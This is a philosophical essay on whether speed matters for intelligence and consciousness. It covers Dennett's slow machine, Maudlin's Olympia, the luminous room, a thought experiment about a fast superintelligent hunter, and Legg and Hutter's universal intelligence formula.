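The argument depends mostly on step 3. *Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) makes a useful comparison, though for a different purpose. People can build a mousetrap from almost anything, but it has to be able to hold a mouse, so a weak photon can't be a mousetrap. A computation needs only enough distinct states, connected in the right way. The comparison also extends to speed. A mousetrap that takes an hour to close will catch nothing, whereas long division spread over a week is still long division. Dennett uses "mind" to mean something that, like a mousetrap, has to act fast enough to do its job. Anyone who thinks a mind is more like long division will reject step 3, and the story of the two machines gives them no reason to change their view.

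Dennett also claims less than people sometimes attribute to him. He writes that we "may" withhold the title of mind, which he calls an honorific. He thinks speed matters relative to events, and he denies that some critical speed produces a "mysterious emergent effect". He says defenders of machine minds must believe that a suitably programmed computer has a mind if it is fast enough to work with the senses and limbs of a body. This is a sufficient condition, so it doesn't imply that a slower computer has no mind.

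Dennett's view is a version of the timing claim, restricted to practical intelligence, and it leads him to the relativity claim. It doesn't commit him to the survival claim, although the philosopher Peter Suber's direct reply, *Mind and Baud Rate* (1989), describes him as measuring intelligence "by survival and prosperity, in Darwinian terms". The phrase "fend for yourself" does suggest survival, but Dennett's chapter argues from what a body has to do now, without appealing to what natural selection favoured, and his list of the powers that matter includes talking, deciding and investigating.

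The restriction to guiding a body need not exclude the paralysed mathematician. Her brain is fast enough to steer a body if surgeons could reconnect the nerves, so she has the disposition to guide one and lacks only the means to exercise it. The beer-can machine lacks that disposition, because even in a perfect robot body it would be too slow to avoid a car.

### Turning down the speed

Suber asks what would happen to a mind if someone could gradually slow its brain. The mind might stop suddenly at some point, fade slowly, or stay just as sharp but take longer. He came to think the last would follow if a mind cannot notice the gaps between its own computing steps. He points out that a slow processor can run the same software as a fast one and do the same work. But he also notes that a balloon shrinks when cooling slows the air molecules inside it, so some properties of a whole depend on how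 fast its parts move.

The balloon example supports the importance of absolute speed less clearly than it appears to. The balloon shrinks because the air outside still pushes at full strength. If the molecules outside slowed by the same factor and stayed equally densely packed, the balloon would stay roughly the same size. So this example also depends on a ratio between inside and outside, as Dennett's account does.

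Suppose a knob sets the speed of a mind that is working on a proof. Slowed tenfold, the mind needs ten seconds for what was once one second of thought, and can no longer catch a ball or cross a busy road. Slowed a thousandfold, it needs about 17 minutes, so it can't hold a spoken conversation but could correspond by e-mail. Slowed a millionfold, like the beer-can machine, it needs eleven and a half days, and letters would suit it better than e-mail. At every speed, the proof proceeds by the same steps in the same order. As the mind slows, it loses the ability to do one task after another, depending on each task's deadline, but there is no obvious point at which it stops thinking.

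Suber distinguishes two speeds. Internal speed is the rate at which a mind's parts exchange information, and external speed is the rate a creature needs to survive in its surroundings. He accepts that Dennett has shown that external speed matters. But he argues that a creature can act successfully only because something like intelligence has already arisen among its neurons, and that Dennett's argument doesn't establish a minimum speed for that process. Suber concludes that pennies carried at walking pace between pails in different galaxies could be an intelligence if they moved in the right pattern.

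Dennett can accept nearly all of this, because he denied that there is any critical speed. He would only add that the pails are not practically intelligent about anything that happens in less than a few billion years. Suber does not separate intelligence from consciousness. He says the internal speed turns on an "inner light", an image Dennett had used for consciousness. Someone could agree that the pails reason well but doubt that they are conscious.

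### One step every thousand years

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Maudlin as Dennett's opponent, who concludes that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. Maudlin's own claim about slowness is more limited. His subject is consciousness, and he is examining the theory that running the right program is sufficient for it. He imagines a computer that takes one step every thousand years. Somebody might take it apart after each step, scatter the pieces, and reassemble them only when the next step is due. None of this changes which program it runs, so according to the theory, the machine has a conscious experience that lasts for billions of years. He finds this "exceedingly odd", but he can't see how to turn that reaction into a rational objection.

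Pruss (2020), in *timeless flow of consciousness*, considers the opposite extreme, a computation with no delay between steps. Perfectly rigid gears that mesh perfectly would all turn at once, so a big enough set could do a lifetime's computing in a single turn of a crank. Some states would still explain others, but all would occur at the same time. He concludes that either computational theories of mind are false or the felt flow of consciousness requires no real time. No actual gear is perfectly rigid, and Pruss notes that the time inside the mind might be just as real as the time outside it. But his dilemma has the same form as Maudlin's passage. If computation alone makes a mind conscious, how long the computation takes is irrelevant, and anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the theory.

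Maudlin rejects the computational theory of consciousness, though not because of slowness. He describes a machine that runs a program using a row of water troughs as its memory. For any single run, someone could work out beforehand which troughs will fill and which will empty, and build a moving arm that does the same to each trough in turn. The arm computes nothing, since it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. Maudlin then adds many copies of the original machine, all jammed, and arranges for one of them to start if a trough is ever in an unexpected state. The combined machine, which he calls Olympia, meets the definition of running the program, even though the copies never move on this run. If running the program is enough for a toothache, Olympia has one. But if somebody hangs a thin piece of metal in the gears of the idle copies so that they can't start, Olympia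 no longer runs the program and the toothache disappears, although the metal has changed none of the machine's movements. Maudlin finds this incredible and concludes that no computational theory of consciousness can be right. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replies that he has misunderstood the difference between a method of computing something and the actual computations.

Maudlin thinks intelligence is more of a disposition than consciousness is, so what Olympia would have done in other circumstances may matter more to whether she is intelligent than to whether she is conscious. But he doubts that this saves a purely computational account of intelligence. On that account, putting the metal in place would change Olympia from solving a problem intelligently to solving it stupidly, even though her movements would be exactly the same.

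Maudlin denies that running the same program is enough to make two machines the same sort of mind, which weakens one common defence of the slow machine. But the slow machine can share more than a program with the fast one. If its beer cans are connected part for part like the fast machine, they affect one another in the same causal pattern, only more slowly. Maudlin leaves open whether a brain made of water pipes with the right causal pattern could be conscious, and his argument doesn't require the water to flow quickly.

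Dennett could grant all of this. A machine that has one toothache in a billion years would be a strange case of consciousness, but being conscious would not make it fast enough to cross a road safely.

### The luminous room

Slowness could also distort people's judgment about the Chinese room without being a defect in the room. Churchland and Churchland note that people may be tempted to complain that the room computes with "absurd slowness", and report Searle's answer that speed is irrelevant, since a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. To show how such judgments can go wrong, the Churchlands imagine a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light is an electromagnetic wave. The critic has a man wave a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, this makes electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves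 cannot be light.

The man is waving the magnet about 10<sup>15</sup> times too slowly. At one wave per second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, while the waves of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. The room does contain radiation of the same kind as light, but it is far too weak and its waves far too long for a human eye to respond, so the critic is wrong to trust his eyes here.

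Churchland and Churchland use the story against Searle's premise that manipulating symbols can never produce meaning. They still agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, because it follows rules about symbols one by one instead of transforming whole patterns of signals as a brain does. They are more generous to a variant in which Searle replaces the man with a gymnasium full of people, each acting as part of a network. They calculate that a faithful version would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. They argue that if anyone could assemble it, it would be a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain", and the default assumption should be that it thinks.

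This is a plainer denial that thinking requires speed than anything in Maudlin. The two philosophers criticise serial computers largely for being slow at jobs that brains do quickly. But if a brain made of people can think slowly, slowness can't be what prevents a serial computer from thinking. They have to rely on their other objection, that it matters how a system arrives at its answers.

In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Steven Pinker uses the luminous room to argue that Searle has slowed the mental computations to a range in which people no longer think of them as understanding, because understanding is ordinarily much faster. The error he describes is concluding that "rapid waves cannot be light either", which is a mistake about fast systems. His argument therefore needs only the premise that a verdict on a slow system doesn't carry over to a fast one,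 so he doesn't have to claim that the slow room understands. Dennett could use the same premise. In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) says that computation is independent of the physical medium that carries it. That suggests he would accept that the beer-can machine computes as well as any other, but he treats whether its computing deserves the word "understanding" as mostly a question about English.

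Physicists could show that low- and high-frequency electromagnetic waves obey the same equations and travel at the same speed. Nobody has equally good evidence that a slow computation and a fast thought are the same kind of thing, which weakens the comparison with light. Churchland and Churchland make the same point about the computational theory in general, since their imaginary Maxwell has to ask for a research programme before he can win the argument. The luminous room gives people a reason to distrust their feeling that the slow room is mindless, but no evidence that the room has a mind.

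The magnet analogy also helps Dennett in a way its inventors didn't intend. "Light" can mean all electromagnetic radiation or only the narrow band that human eyes detect. Whether radiation is visible depends partly on the eyes, much as practical intelligence depends partly on the pace of events. Dennett can agree that the slow room does the same kind of thing as a fast thinker, as the magnet does the same kind of thing as a lamp, and still argue that the room is too slow to be intelligent in practice, just as the magnet's radiation is invisible to people.

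### A quadrillion to one

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall guesses in a post for the Foresight Institute that the Chinese room would be slower than a person by "probably a quadrillion-to-one", or 10<sup>15</sup>. Sejnowski's estimate for the brain gives the same figure if the man in the room performs one operation per second. At that rate, the room would take about 32 million years to give an answer that takes a Chinese speaker one second. Searle stipulates that nobody could tell the room's answers from a native speaker's, but this can be true only of the written text, because the delay would reveal the difference.

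Hall asks how much of the lost time a better program could recover, rather than concluding that the room is stupid. Suppose the room is running an AI that keeps rewriting its own program to be more efficient, while the man keeps handling cards at the same rate. Let *I* be intelligence in the everyday sense, which Hall takes to include speed, and let *f* be the number of operations per second. Then *e* = *I*/*f* measures how much intelligence the program gets from each operation. If *e* could grow without limit, so could *I*, and the room would eventually hold a conversation in real time or faster. A man turning over cards clearly can't do that, so *e* must have an upper limit.

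Better methods can save a surprising amount of time before they reach such a limit. Suppose the man has to find a name in an alphabetical directory of a billion entries, and looking at each entry takes him one second. If he starts at the beginning, he may need 32 years. If he opens the directory in the middle, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats this with the rest, he needs about 30 looks, or half a minute. No method that relies on comparing names can guarantee a much faster search. To make up the whole quadrillion-fold difference on a one-second answer, a program would have to reduce 10<sup>15</sup> operations to one, and one operation is hardly enough to read the question. Hall's argument proves that there is a limit but not where it is, so a room thousands or millions of times more efficient than Searle's remains possible.

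His argument is about intelligence, and since he counts speed as part of it, he is closer to Dennett than to Searle. But his formula separates two causes of slowness that Dennett's example does not. Dennett's two machines run the same program, so they have the same *e* and differ only in *f*. Whether they are equally intelligent depends on which quantity "intelligence" refers to. The directory example suggests that people care a good deal about *e*, since opening the directory in the middle is a clever idea and turning the pages faster is not.

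Hall also shows what goes wrong if we ignore time altogether. With enough paper and patience, anyone who can follow instructions could work through the program of a superintelligent AI, and in that sense would be as powerful as any possible mind. Crediting whoever or whatever produced the program doesn't remove the difficulty, because it also arises with a program that tries every possible combination until a safe opens, which isn't clever even though it never fails given unlimited time.

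So anyone who wants to call the slow machine intelligent needs some limit on effort, or exhaustive search will count as intelligent too. That limit could be measured in steps instead of seconds. The beer-can machine takes exactly as many steps as its fast twin, whereas the program that tries every combination takes vastly more. A limit on steps would therefore exclude exhaustive search but not the slow machine, and it wouldn't depend on the pace of the outside world.

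### What a slow mind could learn

Most of these replies are compatible with Dennett's view if he separates the ability to think from the ability to cope. Maudlin's reply is about consciousness and Pinker's is about when people are willing to speak of understanding, so neither disputes the claim that a slow machine can't look after itself. The Churchlands' slow brain conflicts with step 3 of Dennett's argument if "mind" there means anything that thinks, but not with his remark about practical intelligence.

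The separation is less clean for learning. Dennett writes that relative speed is crucial because it allows "the right sorts" of interaction between an organism and its environment. That interaction includes taking in information as well as acting. If the fast machine can just keep up with what its cameras record, the slow one needs about 2,700 years to process each day of film. It would have to discard nearly all of the film or fall further and further behind. Dennett's story gives both machines the same program. But if that program depends on what the machine has learned about the world, the slow one could hardly have acquired it by living here, and somebody would have had to copy it from a faster mind.

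Speed matters for understanding as well. Dennett thinks a running program gets its meaning from what it does in the world, and he says the right program "on a suitably fast machine" is enough for meaning. He doesn't say that a slower machine would mean nothing. But if a thing's thoughts are about cars because it can notice cars and respond to them, a machine that has never responded to a car in time has a weaker claim to be thinking about cars.

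A defender of the slow machine can answer that it needs information to arrive more slowly. A letter that the fast machine reads in a minute would take the slow one nearly two years, so it could keep up with one letter every two years. From such letters it could learn a lot about mountains, planetary orbits and prime numbers. It could also have true beliefs about traffic in general, though it couldn't form a belief about an approaching car before the car reached it.

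## The thought experiment of a fast hunter, and whether intelligence is relative

Dennett's slow machine can't step out of the way of a car, because the car arrives long before the machine notices it. People would be just as helpless if a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, hunted whoever was watching it. It could think and move so quickly that it would catch them all before any of them decided to run. If a machine a million times too slow for traffic isn't intelligent, it is hard to see how people a million times too slow for the hunter could be intelligent.

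This exact thought experiment seems to have no well-known published source, though parts of it do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes aliens a thousand times faster than humans, but they pose no threat. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) describe a danger closer to the hunter's. They expect engineers to redesign roads for much faster machines once the last human driver retires, and they think people should then stay off those roads, just as snails should avoid highways.

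### How slow people would look

If an agent thinks *k* times as fast as a person, an event that lasts *d* seconds gives it as much time to think as *kd* seconds would give the person. People take about a quarter of a second to react to something unexpected.

| Event | Length for a person | At a ratio of 1,000 | At a ratio of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human reaction | 0.25 seconds | about 4 minutes | nearly 3 days |
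| A cup falling one metre | 0.45 seconds | 7.5 minutes | 5 days |
| A long spoken sentence | 10 seconds | nearly 3 hours | 116 days |
| One day | 24 hours | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |

A passage posted as *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) describes a copy of a human mind on hardware that runs it 10,000 times faster than a brain. It could read a book in a few seconds, and it would watch a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (For a fall of one metre, an hour and a quarter is nearer the mark.)

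Nobody knows whether a mind could run this fast. According to the Conscious Entities post *It's not Intelligence* (2016), assuming that human-style thinking speeds up along with the computer begs the question, since neurons may already be close to a natural optimum. The post suggests first building a robot that runs a million times faster than a cheetah. A cheetah reaches about 30 metres per second, so the robot would have to run at a tenth of the speed of light. The hunter's body therefore can't be sped up as much as its mind, but a much slower body is enough. At 20 metres per second, the hunter covers five metres before its victim starts to move. If it thinks 1,000 times faster than its victim, that quarter of a second gives it the equivalent of about four minutes to plan.

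The hunter would also find parts of the world too fast for it. A comment on *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* gives a real example from electronic markets. Trading machines decide so quickly that they can't usefully communicate with equally fast machines more than a few kilometres away, because the situation changes before the message arrives. If we measure intelligence by the ability to keep up with events, some events will be too fast for any mind.

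### Two arguments from the hunter

If intelligence requires fending for oneself in real time, people would stop being intelligent when a hunter too fast for them landed, although nothing in their brains had changed. A chess player unaware of the landing might make her twentieth move just before it and her twenty-first just after. Even if both moves were equally good and she found them in the same way, only the first would be the work of an intelligent person. If the hunter left, she would become intelligent again. Most people would rather give up the requirement than accept these conclusions.

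The argument assumes that a person can't lose her intelligence without changing internally. Some things can lose a property without changing internally. A key, for example, can no longer open a door once a locksmith has changed the lock. A defender of the requirement could say that intelligence is like the key's power to open the door. But we use intelligence to explain what people do, and the chess player's twenty-first move has the same explanation as her twentieth, so whatever explains it must be present in her on Tuesday.

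The hunter's cleverness also makes no difference to the argument. An avalanche too fast to outrun would leave skiers just as unable to fend for themselves, but it would not make them less intelligent.

One can count speed as part of intelligence and still reject the conclusion. Hall does count it, in his post for the Foresight Institute, but he means operations per second, and the hunter doesn't change how many of those a brain performs. Zheng and Meister estimate the speed of human behaviour in a different unit, at about 10 bits per second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, this is the amount of uncertainty about the outcome of a task that a person can remove each second. A fast typist produces two words a second, with five characters to a word and about one bit of information per character, because English is so predictable. That makes 10 bits per second, and it would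 still be 10 with the hunter in the next town. (Panic might slow the typist down, but panic is a change inside the typist.)

In the other argument, nothing can hurt the hunter. It needs no food or repairs, and it hunts because its makers gave it that goal. It predicts where people will hide, leaves false exits open for them, and learns from its mistakes. None of this helps it survive, because it would survive anyway, so according to the survival claim it isn't intelligent. If its victims also don't count as intelligent because they fail to survive, then nobody in the hunt is intelligent. That conclusion is odd, because the hunter is outwitting its victims.

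A defender might answer that the hunter's abilities would protect it if something threatened it. That seems fair, but by the same reasoning the victims are intelligent too, since their abilities would protect them if the hunter were slower. The defender could allow adding hypothetical threats but not removing real ones. The hunter would then count as intelligent and its victims would not, but this brings back the original problem that the victims fail to count only because the hunter exists.

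The invulnerable hunter is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence depends on survival, but not to the claim that it depends on real-time pressure, since the hunter meets every deadline that matters to it. But it seems intelligent more because it plans than because it is fast. A bullet also reaches people before they can react, and it isn't intelligent. The Fight to Spread Life, a newsletter, lists simple predators that catch cleverer animals, such as praying mantises that eat hummingbirds and crocodiles that eat mammals. A mantis can catch a hummingbird without outthinking it, so the capture is poor evidence that the hummingbird was less intelligent.

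### Can the survival view absorb the hunter?

If the claim covers only practical intelligence, as Dennett restricts it, then people would lose that kind when the hunter arrived and keep any other kind they have. This is consistent, and it removes most of the conflict, since the critics never claimed that people could escape. But people would keep some practical intelligence too. A plumber could still find a leak and a nurse could still notice that a patient was getting worse, because water and illness would keep their old pace. Each task has its own useful time *T*, and the hunter shortens *T* only for the task of escaping. To conclude that people had lost all their practical intelligence, the defender would have to count escape as outweighing every other task. Perhaps it does on the survival view, since people must be alive to do anything else. But then calling people unintelligent would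 only describe their chances of survival.

The defender could instead judge an organism by the environment in which its abilities evolved, whereas Dennett looks to its current one. This reply fits the idea of evolutionary function, and Zheng and Meister's explanation of how people manage with so little speed supports it. They say that our ancestors chose a niche where the world is slow enough for survival, and that people need the full 10 bits per second only in the worst situations. In the niches of snails and worms, threats and opportunities change more slowly still. Judged by the environment in which they evolved, people would be no less capable when facing the hunter, just as a snail is no less capable when it is on a highway.

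The ancestral standard classifies the victims correctly, but it also counts as intelligent the slow minds that the defender wanted to exclude. On a planet where the predators, the weather and everything else that matters were a million times slower than on Earth, a creature could evolve to think a million times more slowly than a person and still cope perfectly well. By the ancestral standard, it would remain intelligent on Earth even if it were too slow to avoid a car. It differs from Dennett's beer-can machine only in its ancestry. Making intelligence depend on ancestry raises the same problem as Swampman, and the standard can't be applied to the machine, which has no ancestors.

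Treating intelligence as a matter of degree would avoid the conclusion that the hunter removes it entirely. Suppose that a person's score is the share of situations she handles successfully, and that on Monday it is 90 per cent. On Tuesday half of her situations involve the hunter, and she fails in all of those. Her score drops to 45 per cent, so she is half as intelligent as she was the day before, although her brain is the same. This is no easier to believe than that she lost her intelligence entirely. If the score were based on a fixed list of situations, whether or not she ever met them, it would stay the same. Whether the hunter has any effect therefore depends on which situations are counted, and treating intelligence as a matter of degree does not settle that.

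People could also do their thinking before the hunter appears. The condition *t* ≤ *T* assumes that thinking starts when the event does. With a warning time *W*, people need only *t* ≤ *W* + *T*. They could design a trap in advance, and it would then act at the speed of a spring or a falling body. A pit would work well. At a ratio of 1,000, the hunter would have 7.5 minutes to think during a one-metre fall, but nothing to push against. The Fight to Spread Life makes a similar point about webs, narrow trails and ambushes, which help a simple predator catch cleverer prey by leaving the prey little room to decide.

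Preparation has limits because the hunter gets time as well. A year of digging gives it the equivalent of a thousand years to notice the pits, so the plan works only if the hunter isn't paying attention or physically can't escape. The reply also weakens the timing claim more than it defends it. If foresight can make up for slow reactions, a mind that is always late in an emergency can still look after itself, given enough warning. And if two villages dig equally well-planned pits but the hunter happens to fall into only one village's, the survivors are luckier than the people in the other village, but no more intelligent.

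### What the hunter changes

The speed of other agents could affect four things, and "intelligence is relative" makes a different claim about each.

- Success: whether people get what they are trying to get, which in this case is to escape.
- The usefulness of an ability: how much it helps them succeed where they are.
- The standard: how much ability something needs before anyone calls it intelligent.
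- The ability itself: what someone can do under stated conditions.

Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it because of how the thing itself is, and relational if it also depends on something else. An astronaut's mass is intrinsic, at least in everyday physics, but her weight is relational, since she weighs a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth. Success and usefulness are also relational. A talent for long-term planning is less useful once the hunter arrives, because few people will live long enough to carry out their plans.

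The standard for "intelligent" works more like the standard for "tall". A man who is tall in his family may be short in his basketball team, though his height is the same in both. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives a real example of such a standard moving. People regarded mastery of chess as a high point of human intellect until machines achieved it, and afterwards it no longer seemed enough. Living alongside the hunter might likewise move the standard for "intelligent" beyond human reach, but people would still be just as good at chess as before.

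The hunter might judge people by its own speed and find them unintelligent. In a blog post about the Chinese room, Shapira (2011) points out that if a Chinese speaker's brain ran a trillion times more slowly, an onlooker would see only slow and soulless activity among neurons. At a ratio of a million, a person would seem to the hunter to take months to finish a sentence, and it could easily mistake people for something like plants. It would then be making the same mistake as the critic in the luminous room, who judges a process by how it looks at the wrong speed. Marcus Hutter distinguishes the insiders of a sped-up virtual world, who notice no change, from the outsiders, who do.

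The hunter doesn't change people's ability to solve problems. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though the foam keeps it from breaking when someone drops it. Similarly, people who could work out an escape in ten seconds still have that ability when the hunter gives them a hundredth of a second. Let *g*(*T*) be the probability that someone solves a given problem when a solution stays useful for a time *T*, and suppose *g* is 0.95 at ten seconds and zero at a hundredth of a second. The hunter shortens *T* from ten seconds to a hundredth of a second, so the chance of escape falls from 0.95 to zero. But the whole function describes what the person can do, and the hunter doesn't change it. The value at a hundredth of a second was already zero before the hunter arrived, so the hunter exposed a limit that people always had.

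Someone could still define intelligence as the value of *g* at the *T* set by a person's present surroundings. This definition is coherent, and it would make intelligence a relational disposition, like the key's power to open a particular door. But a person's intelligence would then vary with where she is, and we would need another word for what she takes with her when she moves, which most people already call "intelligence". So success and usefulness are relative, and so is the standard for intelligence if people choose to set it by comparison. On the ordinary understanding of ability, the hunter example gives no reason to think that the ability itself is relative.

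### Egan's aliens and the very large notebook

The science fiction writer Greg Egan goes further and suggests that much faster aliens would not be on a higher intellectual level than people. In Russell Blackford's *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he says that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning. He compares this to Turing completeness, the ability to compute whatever a universal Turing machine can. With enough patience for swapping floppy disks, he could program his 1988 Amiga to do anything his 2008 iMac did, "apart from responding to external events in real time". He suspects that minds are similar, in that other beings might think faster or have more facts to hand but would use the same general-purpose tools. So with patience and "a very large notebook", people could understand whatever billion-year-old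 aliens had to tell them.

The hunter fits Egan's exception about real time. An obvious reply to Egan is that the exception matters more than the rule. Aliens who came to trade or to conquer would be unlikely to wait while people worked things out in their notebooks, and much smaller differences in speed already decide who wins a contract or answers first in class. Speed can matter even without an opponent. If astronomers find an asteroid that will hit their planet in ten years, a species that thinks a thousand times faster than humans has the equivalent of ten thousand years to decide what to do.

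Egan could agree with all of this, because it concerns success. He denies that the winners would understand anything the losers never could, and a faster hunter can win without understanding anything more deeply.

His appeal to patience is more doubtful, because a human lifetime limits how much anyone can learn. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in information at about 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. If what the aliens knew filled 4 terabytes, learning it would take a thousand such lifetimes. A thousand people could divide the work, but none of them would understand all of it.

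Even if people lived forever, the notebook would raise another problem. Turing completeness guarantees only that a person could carry out every step of an alien's reasoning, and she might do that without understanding it, like Searle in the Chinese room. A reader commenting on *Interview with Greg Egan* makes a related objection, that grasping complex relationships requires enough working memory to hold many parts in mind at once. Writing the parts in a notebook doesn't let anyone see them all together. But mathematicians have always used paper to understand proofs that they couldn't hold in their heads, so it is unclear how far the objection applies.

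Another reader argues that earthworms have neurons too, so by Egan's reasoning they should be able to understand people. This isn't quite fair, since Egan's threshold is abstract reasoning, which worms haven't reached. But the example does raise the question of whether there is a further threshold above the human one. Egan only suspects that there isn't. A third comment compares two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka, that run on the same hardware. Rybka's chess rating is about 400 Elo points higher, which gives it an expected score of about 91 per cent against Chessmaster. So one reasoner can be much better than another on the same hardware because it has better methods. Chessmaster would make up some of the difference with more time per move, which supports Egan a little, but how much time it would need depends on how good its methods are.

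### Is there one scale?

Calling the hunter more intelligent than its victims seems to require a scale that measures both. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no such scale exists. Their definition of intelligence, which is close to Legg and Hutter's, covers a great many goals and environments. A formula could weight them all and give some creature an intelligence of 3.56, but another formula, about equally plausible, would give a very different number. Animals are also hard to rank. Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* mentions digger wasps, which have tiny brains but use tools, and shrews, which have some of the highest neuron densities among mammals but aren't especially clever.

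Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that few environments suit human beings. Nearly all of anyone's plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or interstellar space, and people can't detect electrical fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. They think that putting a language model on a server in the desert with no power supply and then calling it unintelligent may be as unfair as a dolphin complaining about human skills at sea. Human plans would also fail in the hunter's world. We should make the same allowance for the beer-can machine, which is as poorly suited to an ordinary street as people are to the deep sea.

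Kevin Kelly goes further on his blog, The Technium, writing that because intelligence has more than one dimension, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. That doesn't follow. A mind that does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, ranks at least as high under any non-negative weighting of the tasks, so comparing the two doesn't require a single scale. A sped-up copy of a person looks like such a case, since it gives the same answers sooner. The objection to a single scale is therefore weakest when speed is the only difference, which is the case that matters most for the relativity claim.

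A faster copy might not do better at everything. If it ran a million times faster, it would have to remember what it was doing for 2,700 subjective years to finish a day's errand, and nothing suggests that human memory or patience could last that long. A comment on *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* argues that an AI needn't mind the wait if the result is worth having. This may be true of a mind designed for waiting, but such a mind would differ from a person in more than speed.

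How much credit a faster mind deserves also depends on what a test is for. Zheng and Meister mention that in tournaments of the strategy game StarCraft, programs may play against people only if the organisers slow the programs' actions to a rate that humans can sustain. A program that wins under this rule cannot have won by acting faster than a person can. Without the rule, it might win with a worse strategy because it acts faster. Anyone who expresses intelligence as a single number also has to decide how much weight to give speed, even if that weight is zero.

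## Mathematical definitions with and without a clock

One well-known measure of intelligence gives speed no weight at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took their verbal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and replaced each part of it with mathematics. The result is a single number for any agent:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*μ*, *π*)

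In words, an agent's universal intelligence is its expected success in every possible environment, added up so that simpler environments count for more.

### The formula, symbol by symbol

The letter *π* (pi) stands for the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every possible history of what the agent has seen, received and done. The rule could describe a computer program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

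The letter *μ* (mu) stands for an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

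*V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. The total may never exceed 1. Without this limit, comparing two agents can require deciding how much early rewards matter. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36, and the explorer doesn't catch up until round 640. Which agent is better depends on the weight given to early rewards, and Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a figure for that. With the limit, rewards must eventually shrink or stop, and each environment's schedule of rewards determines how much an early start is worth.

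*K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string has high complexity. The term 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Σ means we add up the results for all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards stay within the limit.

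IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does well only at chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher.

Survival has no special place in the formula, and Legg and Hutter use a story to separate it from intelligence. A questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn, and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will certainly say yes, but the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

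The measure has problems unrelated to time. No program can calculate *K* for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say this makes a practical test hard to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as the reason for favouring simple environments. This preference is also very strong. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the sixteen or so simplest environments would have about 95 per cent of the weight.

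### Why thinking costs nothing

The agent and the environment take turns, as in chess without a clock. The environment produces an observation and a reward, and nothing else happens until the agent chooses an action. The next reward is the same whether the agent takes a year to choose or chooses at once.

The rule *π* maps each history to an action, but does not include how long the choice takes. Two machines with the same *π* have the same score, because the score depends on nothing else about the agent. Dennett's beer-can machine and its fast twin run the same program, so they are equally intelligent on this measure.

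AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible universal intelligence score. On each turn, it considers every environment that could have produced its history so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, works through all the possible futures, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this, and a machine that tried to follow the procedure exactly would never finish choosing its first action. According to the timing claim, such a machine is not intelligent at all, even though the procedure it follows is the one that defines the highest-scoring agent.

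The number of turns an agent takes does affect its score. An agent that learns from fewer observations can collect rewards before they run out, and Legg and Hutter suggest calling such an agent "data efficient". Consider again the program that opens a safe by trying every combination, and suppose the reward for opening the safe halves with every turn. If the program has to try a million combinations on the safe itself, it will almost certainly earn next to nothing. But if it has an exact model of the lock, it can try them all in memory during a single turn, without reducing the reward, and then open the safe on its first attempt.

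Legg and Hutter argue that mentioning limited resources in a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent is already subject to them, so the definition needn't mention them. If some new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to call the resulting, immensely powerful machines unintelligent. Legg and Hutter add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

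They take the same view of the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. If a machine does well in a huge range of environments, they don't care whether its algorithm is clever or absurdly inefficient. They agree that efficiency matters to engineers, but they treat it as a separate quantity, much like Hall's intelligence per operation.

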